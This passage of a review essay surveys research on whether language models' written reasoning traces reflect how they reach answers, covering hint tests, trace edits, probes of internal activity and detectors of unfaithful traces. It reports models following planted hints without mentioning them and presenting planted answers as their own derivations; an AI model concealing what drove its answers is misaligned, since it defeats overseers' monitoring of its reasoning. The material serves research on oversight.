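These models responded to the altered detail in many cases, since a model that ignored it would have repeated the old diagnosis almost every time. But they kept the old diagnosis more often than they found the new one. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more susceptible because they have learned the common patterns better. Their evidence for this comes largely from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since they found no meaningful relation between size and robustness across all the models. GPT-5 also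 got both cases right more often than any other model tested on its own.

The trap cases are like the one-solution chess problem because the familiar answer is wrong in both. The experts solved that problem, which showed that they could find the shorter mate, but MedEinst has no equivalent check. It would need a third version of each case, without misleading details such as the relative's collapsed lung, to show whether the model can recognise the second disease at all. The cases are also hard, since Chen and colleagues chose ones in which two diseases were almost equally probable. Some of the errors may therefore come from poor knowledge of the second disease rather than a bias towards the first.

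The researchers' checks on their cases provide some evidence against that explanation. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each trap case supported the new diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least two of them accepted. Four physicians later reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%. All three judges were also among the models tested, so they evidently often accepted a diagnosis proposed to them that they didn't reach unaided, much as the shorter mate looked obvious to chess experts who already knew it.

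Chen and colleagues also examined the traces behind the errors. For GPT-5, over 35% of these traces omitted the decisive detail, 43% mentioned it but gave it too little weight, and 22% explained it away. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these groups, though human experts checked a sample. A trace that omits the blood clot looks like a player's neglect of h6, but a detail can affect an answer without appearing in the trace, as the hint tests below show.

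Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested somewhat newer models on 30 riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed. Nine models solved 84.9% of the riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions, because they kept looking for a trick. All nine did worse on the altered versions, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro losing the most accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the altered versions literally, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to them.

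This experiment links the errors to familiarity more directly than MedEinst does. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. We would expect this if remembering the original answer interferes with solving the altered version.

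The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining answers came from people with no familiar solution to overcome. A fairer comparison with the chess studies would use only people who knew the riddles well. The models answered with their thinking mode switched off and gave only one-sentence explanations, so the results don't show whether a longer trace would have helped or what it would have contained.

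### Adding a hint

A hint test checks whether a trace mentions something that changed the answer. A researcher records a model's answer to a question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the cue was probably responsible, and the researcher looks for it in the trace. The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

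If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge it, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) adds two precautions. It uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, with hints towards wrong answers, so a switch is unlikely to reflect the model's own confusion. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model can choose a hinted multiple-choice option by chance.

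Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that cues such as an expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the MedEinst group) tested models trained to produce long traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When training rewarded models for exploiting a cue, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

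Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that invited consistency. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general.

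Part of the variation comes from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Comparisons between studies that use different classification methods are therefore rough.

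The newest of these tests includes several models from 2026. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple and complex hints on 11 models. The simple hint was a wrong answer planted in information surrounding the question. The complex hint concealed the wrong answer in a small calculation. In one version, the model had to number the letters from A = 0, add the numbers for X and D, and find the remainder after dividing by 4:

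(23 + 3) ÷ 4 = 6, remainder 2, which stands for option C

If a model needs written steps to do this sum, following the hint must leave some sign of it in the trace. Scott Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues wanted to know whether it held more widely.

All 11 models followed the simple hint more often than they chose the same wrong answer without it. The researchers measured how much of this was hidden by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and subtracting the share on which it chose that answer without the hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 3 for gpt-oss-120b. With complex hints, the difference fell to about zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hints fairly often, but its traces almost always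 showed the calculation.

This supports the view that a trace is more informative when the model needs it to work out the answer. But a model that ignores the complex hint may have been unable to decode it or may have become less willing to use it after reasoning openly, and Dhoot and colleagues can't tell which. Models also differ in which hints they need a trace to decode. Claude Opus 4.8 could decode hints based on multiplying long numbers almost as well without a trace as with one, while most of the other models could not.

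The models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently, so necessity can't be the whole explanation either. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this habit. In a separate experiment, they compared four training stages of one model, OLMo-3. After an early stage, the traces often contained the correct solution and a remark that it conflicted with the planted answer, but the model then adopted the planted answer anyway. After the next stage, the model adopted the planted answer less often, but when it did, its trace was more likely to present a new derivation of that answer as the model's own reasoning.

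When a hint changes an answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer, but its steps may still be true and may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They tested three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. When they replaced these traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with rates of up to 60%. In those cases, the trace had helped produce the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

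Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many traces for each question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure approached 90% with 16 traces. But if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is already

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads a single trace would still miss the hint most of the time. Extra traces made little difference for hints in hidden information or visual marks.

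Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either, because the model may have reached the answer by its own reasoning and then remarked that the professor agrees. Even a full acknowledgment of the hint is little evidence that the rest of the trace is faithful. A model could truthfully report that it followed the professor's suggestion and still write "let me consider the other options" without really considering them.

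### Changing the trace

Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by altering those steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four ways to do this and tried them on a large model of the time, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
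- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots, which gave the model as much text to process but no content.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace, in case its exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share with four or more is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued with 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer evidently depended on the altered step.

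The model used its traces much more in some subjects than in others. On algebra problems, the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, while on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions without a trace, so it had little need of one. Dots in place of a trace did not improve accuracy, and rewording the trace made little difference, which suggests that the traces helped because of their content.

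If inserting a mistake into the trace changes the answer, the model was using the trace. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have settled on its answer before writing the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down. Researchers can also look for the first possibility in the model's internal activity. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

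Removing a model's earlier reasoning can also show whether that reasoning keeps the model on its first idea. *AhaPro* (2026) studied models solving rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words, at points where their candidate answer was wrong. Two models, Q3.7 and Q3.8, kept the wrong candidate 56.7% and 47.7% of the time in one condition, and 25.0% and 9.1% in the other. The condition labels suggest that the earlier reasoning was present in the first and absent in the second. If so, the models were more likely to keep their first idea when they could see what they had already written. But giving up a wrong idea did not always lead to the right one. Q3.8 had the correct answer among its new candidates for nine of 44 puzzles in both conditions.

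### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) brings these tests together by treating reasoning as a route from the prompt (P) through the trace (C) to the answer (A). A model can also go directly from the prompt to the answer. The paper sets three requirements for a faithful trace.

| Requirement | Meaning | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
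| Sufficiency | The trace contains enough information to determine the answer | H(A \| C) is low |
| Completeness | Once we know the trace, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 |
| Necessity | Changing the trace changes the answer | A depends causally on C |

H measures how uncertain the answer is once we know the trace. It is one bit if the trace leaves two answers equally likely, and zero if the trace determines the answer. I measures how much the prompt would reduce that uncertainty. A hint that changes the answer but not the trace violates completeness, because we need the prompt to predict the answer. Cutting the trace or adding mistakes to it tests necessity.

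A trace can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A trace that ends with "so the answer is B" may be sufficient, but the model might have answered B without it. Another trace may be necessary because the answer depends on its arithmetic, but incomplete because an unmentioned hint also affected the answer. Similarly, a chess player's remark that the smothered mate is quickest would let us predict the announced answer, but it wouldn't explain why the player failed to find a shorter mate.

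These properties are difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues estimated sufficiency by giving the trace to a second model and measuring its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two, they either blocked the model's access to the prompt or the trace as it produced the answer, or calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each. They then compared the measures with a hint test, in which Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 89.4% of its switched answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint test, but measuring necessity by blocking the trace reversed that order. This agreement is weak support, because a random ranking of two models would match the hint test half the time.

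### Correct answers with invalid traces

None of these requirements guarantees that a trace is logically correct. Logical correctness is hard to check in ordinary language, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

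A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, mixes in some irrelevant facts, and asks for the total number of organs. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. (The arithmetic starts again from 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16.)

After training only on valid traces, the model rarely gave a correct answer with an invalid trace on problems of familiar length. The share of correct answers with invalid traces was 0.5% at 15 operations, but it rose to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 384 had no errors of form or arithmetic. The program found the errors in these traces only by comparing them with the problem, and in nearly every case a step had used the wrong quantity.

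The program checks each step strictly. In one of the researchers' examples, each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh, and both numbers are 21. The program would reject a step that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands per manatee, even though their equality is given in the problem. Some "invalid" traces may therefore contain harmless shortcuts. Others reach the right answer by luck, which is easier because only 23 answers are possible and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

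Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. They swapped the traces between unrelated problems for some models and scrambled the words in the first part of each trace for others. The table shows how often these models answered correctly.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 99% | 60% |
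| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 99% | 75% | 28% |
| Swapped between problems | 82% | 20% | 17% |
| None | 88% | 25% | 18% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the familiar-length problems correctly while writing about quantities from other problems. A model that wrote no trace did slightly better, at 88% (last row of the table). Both models succeeded mainly on short problems, which they could solve without written steps. They did badly on long problems, where valid traces made a large difference. The swapped-trace result therefore shows that a model can write an irrelevant trace and still answer correctly. It doesn't show that the irrelevant trace helped.

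A trace can be invalid as a whole and still help to produce the answer. With 30% of the sentences in its traces scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the one without traces. No complete trace passed the check, but the readable part at the end still contained useful work.

Another result resembles the Einstellung effect. In training, the question was always about the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes calculated the later ones too. The share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems. At least 89% of the unnecessary quantities lay on the familiar route to the end of the chain. The extra steps were uncommon and didn't prevent these correct answers, but they show that a trace can follow a routine from training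 that the question doesn't call for.

Puduppully and colleagues warn that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally, and their experiments did not measure whether the traces were faithful. The models were also tiny by current standards and worked on artificial problems, so the 31.6% can't be used as an estimate for the systems people use.

### Which steps matter

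Traces often contain remarks such as "maybe I made an error, let me check again". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured whether such steps change where the reasoning ends up. They cut the trace just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The difference gives the step's importance, which they call its advantage:

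advantage = share of continuations that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks were worded so similarly that a reader could hardly have known which would matter.

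Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the chance by more than ten percentage points. In mathematical traces from Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps met this standard with thinking mode off, and an even smaller share did with it on. Steps that expressed or dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential in correct solutions, so such remarks sometimes matter. *AhaPro* similarly found that, in rebus traces, only 21.1% of apparent moments of insight in English and 47.5% in Chinese involved a substantial change in the reasoning.

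Other language models were poor at picking out the consequential steps by reading the trace. Even the best one scored only about one ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed, and about one sixth on a separate set of problems. Training models for the task helped, but mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. On correct solutions, the trained models still reached only about 10% to 20% of that maximum.

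Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test, using moral questions about people's behaviour. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the traces without a hint, but in only 15% of those with a hint about the answer. The hint apparently made the answer so predictable that hardly anything the model wrote afterwards could change it, including any remark about the hint itself.

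A large advantage shows that a step redirected the reasoning, or at least that the answer became much more predictable once the model had written it. A necessary step can still have an advantage of zero. If a model needs a certain calculation but would almost always do it anyway, cutting the trace just before the calculation changes nothing, because the model does it again. The same problem affects the study's finding that turning on thinking mode raised the share of responses likely to be correct at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but every continuation still included the reasoning that followed. The model may have solved them reliably by reasoning, without having the answer at the start.

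An importance of zero also doesn't show whether a remark was idle or described a real search that found nothing. Suppose the candidate masters in the chess study had been restarted 50 times from just before they began looking for a shorter mate, and 50 times from just after they gave up. They would probably have announced the smothered mate nearly every time in both cases. Their search would then have had no importance by this measure, even if it was sincere.

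## Language models: reading the answer from internal activity during the reasoning

A language model processes text through dozens of layers of calculation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. These numbers make up the model's internal activity. Researchers who run a model themselves can save them as a second record of its reasoning, alongside the text, and search them for signs of the answer it will eventually give. They can then compare the point where the answer becomes readable in the internal activity with the point where it appears in the written trace.

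Of the tests on language models, this one is closest in form to eye tracking, because both take measurements while the reasoning is happening. It is also more specific than eye tracking, since a look at g8 could mean several things. This test gives the researcher a probability for each possible answer, although it is less clear what that probability means.

### Locating the point of commitment

The studies differ in detail but follow the same procedure.

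1. Split the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
2. After each step, estimate the probability of each answer.
3. Mark the step at which one answer takes over. This is the point of answer commitment.
4. Find the step at which the text reaches that answer, either by searching for the answer's wording or by having another language model read the trace.

Researchers commonly make the estimate in one of three ways. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on internal activity from many traces, using the model's final answers as labels. The logit lens needs no training. A model turns the activity of its last layer into probabilities for the next word, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. In forced answering, researchers cut the trace after a step and make the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did.

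Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, place the commitment at the step with the largest rise in confidence:

rise at step *i* = confidence after step *i* − confidence after step *i* − 1

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead treat the model as committed whenever the probability of the correct answer is above 0.3. They calculate two measures:

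timing gap = step at which the text reaches the answer − step at which the model commits

agreement = steps at which both records have reached the answer, or neither has ÷ all steps

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers a multiple-choice question in eight steps and correctly chooses B, which has a probability of 0.25 before the first step.

| Step | What the text does | Probability of B | Rise |
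|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the question | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Defines a term | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Recalls a fact | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Considers option C | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Considers option D | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 6 | Announces another check | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Gives B as the answer | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 8 | Repeats B | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Both rules place the commitment at step 3. The text reaches B at step 7, so the timing gap is four steps. The records match at steps 1, 2, 7 and 8, so agreement is 4 ÷ 8 = 50%. In steps 4 to 6 the text discusses alternatives, but the probability of B hardly changes.

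### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, the researchers compared a probe, forced answering and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either named the answer the trace was heading for or replied that it couldn't tell.

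A probe that read a single position in the trace predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 32% of the time on the MMLU questions, hardly better than chance with four options. A probe that combined all the positions so far was right 88% of the time, averaged over the whole trace. The same probe trained on random labels was right only 28% of the time, so the probe wasn't computing the answers by itself.

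On the MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where they conclude that the reasoning was genuine. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

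A difference near zero doesn't mean that the two records show the answer at the same time, because a probe with a constant lead over the monitor would also score zero. The researchers also told the monitor that giving no prediction was better than guessing too early. The gap on easy questions therefore shows that the text hadn't yet indicated an answer, though a reader more willing to guess might have found it. The researchers trained their probe only on MMLU questions, which could have made it less accurate on the others, but forced answering needs no training and gave almost the same result.

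Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. The other trace was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and both its answer and the probe's prediction changed.

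The second trace also shows that a rule treating the model as committed once the probe reaches 90% can pick an answer the model later rejects. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 whenever the probe reached 95% on MMLU. This cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most, but not all, of the later text was unnecessary for getting the answer right.

### Doubt, changes of mind and checking

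The monitor also marked each step that contained a self-correction, a sudden realisation or a question about earlier reasoning. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces contained 2.0 such steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that.

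The timing is less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider something in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as at other times. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS sometimes seemed to reconsider before the change. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "after".

Scalena and colleagues checked more directly for alternatives by testing whether a model had been confident of a different answer earlier in the trace. They used forced answering on three open models and left out problems that a model could solve without a trace. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, and 13%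 to 23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model.

In many traces, gpt-oss-20b made one or more confident guesses before the jump and later dropped them. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. After the jump, the text often still contained hedging and rechecking, but confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels. A remark about reconsidering may therefore coincide with a real change of answer when it comes early in a trace, but with no visible change when it comes later.

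To test whether the text after the commitment influenced the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the commitment, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore had some influence, since changing half its numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. The comparison slightly understates that influence, because the model could still rely on the unchanged earlier text.

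*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct link between doubt and an internal state. In three models with 32 billion parameters, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the average trace proposed an answer about eight times. A word like "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals that didn't end the trace.

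The researchers had the models rate their confidence after each proposal and recorded the internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for low ratings from the average for high ones to get a pattern they could add or subtract while a model was writing. Adding it after a proposal partway through a trace reduced the number of further proposals by about four on average, and subtracting it increased the number by almost five. This indicates that expressions of doubt are more than a habit of style. Cheng and colleagues caution that the experiment shows what the internal state can do when manipulated, and that models may rely on it less without intervention.

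When a model proposes the same answer eight times, some of the repetition may be real checking. The probability can stay flat whether a check finds nothing wrong or the model is only repeating itself, and the same is true of a step importance of zero in the study by Du and colleagues. Cases where something is wrong are more informative, such as the sign error in their geometry example. When Cheng and colleagues raised the models' confidence from the start of the trace, the models wrote 8% to 20% less, but one model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, so some of the suppressed doubt was probably useful.

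### Nine models on seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. Using the logit lens, they found that the internal record and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% for one model on a planning task to 92% for another on general knowledge, and depended more on the benchmark than on the model.

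They then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types.

| Type of mismatch | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The records disagree, but the answer's probability hardly changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability changes sharply with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradiction | The records disagree and the internal one is confident | 15.5% |
| Silent correction | The records disagree for several steps, then agree again without comment | 5.2% |
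| Early commitment | The model commits at least two steps before the text reaches the answer | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues call the most common type "confabulated steps" and interpret it as a model continuing to write after it has settled on its answer. In a sample of 314 traces with 1,704 such steps, the committed answer never changed during these steps and had an average probability of 0.85.

This interpretation probably doesn't apply to the whole 58%. The researchers estimate that 85% of continuation steps came from traces without early commitment, and they conclude that continuation is a separate phenomenon. But if the model didn't commit well before the text reached the answer, it had little time to keep writing after committing. The definition requires only that the records disagree and that the probability stays flat, so it would also cover a step where the text has already mentioned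 the answer and the internal probability is still low.

This could happen easily, because the text passed the test once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. A trace that lists all the options before weighing them might pass immediately. The internal measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model chooses, so it is harder to interpret when the model is wrong.

The researchers ran three causal checks. In one, they removed the component of the model's internal activity that corresponds to the answer's wording. This switched the outcome between right and wrong in up to 55% of cases for one model on the planning task, but rarely had any effect on GPQA-Diamond. The 55% figure comes from 20 problems, and the researchers tried the removal at four strengths and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. Some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer,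 so part of the effect may come from general damage to the model's processing.

The researchers also cut traces at a continuation step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The 2.8-point difference is the fairer comparison, because they had chosen the continuation step at which the correct answer was most probable. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the tests that need the most calculation, cutting at the continuation step gave no benefit over cutting nearby.

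Finally, they replaced the text of a continuation step with text from an unrelated trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a different step. This supports the claim that continuation steps contribute little, and also shows that most other single steps could be replaced without changing the result.

Li and colleagues report that traces improved accuracy most where agreement was lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. That result depends on the planning task, ProsQA, without which the correlation is 0.09. On ProsQA the models scored close to zero without a trace and above 94% with one, yet agreement was very low. The researchers attribute this to the model settling its answer long before the text reached it. In one trace the internal probability passed 0.8 at the first step, and more than 30 steps followed. If the answer was already settled at that step,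 it is hard to see why the models did so badly without a trace. The first step may account for nearly all of the improvement, or the logit lens may detect something short of a settled answer.

### The next word or the final answer

Just before a model writes a name, its internal activity must contain what it needs to produce that name, so a readout might detect what the model will write next rather than its final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. In traces that ended correctly, they examined the moment just before the text first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one.

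At that moment, a probe identified the candidate that Qwen3.5-4B was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23% for guessing. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The final answer became readable only just before it appeared in the conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens (word pieces) before the answer to 86% one token before it.

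This objection probably applies to Li and colleagues' results, since the logit lens is built to predict the next word. In one of their mathematics examples, the internal probability of the answer stayed at 0.00 while the text derived a minimum value of 16, then rose to 1.00 at the next step, which only stated the result. The researchers acknowledge that in such cases the method may detect the answer's wording rather than knowledge of the solution.

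The results of Boppana and colleagues are better supported. Han and colleagues used a similar probe on MMLU questions with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and tested only moments when the final answer differed from the next option the text would mention. They could read the final answer much more reliably than the next option. They could also read it before the text had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was following the model's choice. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result.

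A probe can also recover what the model has just read. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes probes that could tell from a model's internal activity whether an analysis of a security flaw contained certain reasoning steps. The probes did well, but their advantage over classifiers that saw only the text was no greater when the model had written the analysis itself than when another model had written it. Finding a reasoning step in the internal activity therefore doesn't show that the step produced the answer.

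### An answer that can still change

Even if a probe reads the right answer from a model's internal activity, the model might not be using that information. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, addressed this by changing the activity. They tested five small models on yes-or-no questions and trained probes on the activity just before the reasoning began. They measured the probes' success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped most.

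Cox and colleagues then pushed the activity towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This changed more answers than equally strong pushes in random directions, so what the probes detected could influence the answer. One model had correctly rejected a statement about Lionel Messi, but after a push it accepted the statement and wrote that he was a basketball player. In the one reasoning model they tested, neither kind of push changed many answers.

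A model can still change its answer even when the early answer is readable and influential. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probes read the answer almost perfectly before the models had written anything. Yet when the researchers replaced the trace with one containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) defines commitment more strictly, counting an early correct answer only if the model never gives a wrong one at a later cut. By that definition, the models usually committed near the end of the trace, even though they could often answer correctly at the start. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also distinguishes an available answer from a stable one, in models that carry out their intermediate steps without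 words.

Du and colleagues let the model continue its reasoning from each point instead of forcing it to answer. When a small model in thinking mode ended with a wrong answer, that answer had been likely from the first step in only 12% of cases. The model moved towards it gradually in 59% and suddenly in 24%. These shifts were less abrupt than the jumps Scalena and colleagues found, perhaps because a model forced to answer immediately can't correct itself.

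### Detecting unfaithful traces

Internal activity may also help identify traces that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal state makes a model more likely to write, including words much later in the text. They compared pairs of traces on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, to find words that separated the two at each layer and stage of the reasoning. Internal activity in the faithful traces was closer to words about the question's context and, later on, to words about checking, while in the unfaithful traces it was closer to words for explaining and reporting.

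A classifier trained on these differences reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1 across five sets of questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful traces that are labeled correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that classified Qwen3's traces from the text alone averaged 0.575, and the best competing method reached 0.655.

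That is a real improvement, but a flag is still not reliable enough to use by itself. If 100 of 1,000 traces were unfaithful and the classifier were right 75% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones. Three out of four flags would be false alarms. Performance also varied widely, and one version of the method scored only 0.603 on a set of biology questions.

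*SIFT* (2026) concerns whether such detectors still work on material unlike their training examples. It suggests that they might detect when the answer is fixed before the trace begins. The anachronism experiment shows why that sign should be interpreted cautiously.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters. The main exception is Boppana and colleagues' comparison of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models trained on its outputs. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy averaged over the trace rose from 55% for the smallest model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for the full model. If the trend continues, stronger models will more often have a readable answer early in the trace on questions of this difficulty. On problems that were hard for DeepSeek-R1, its answers became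 readable only gradually, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen on problems that are hard for stronger models.

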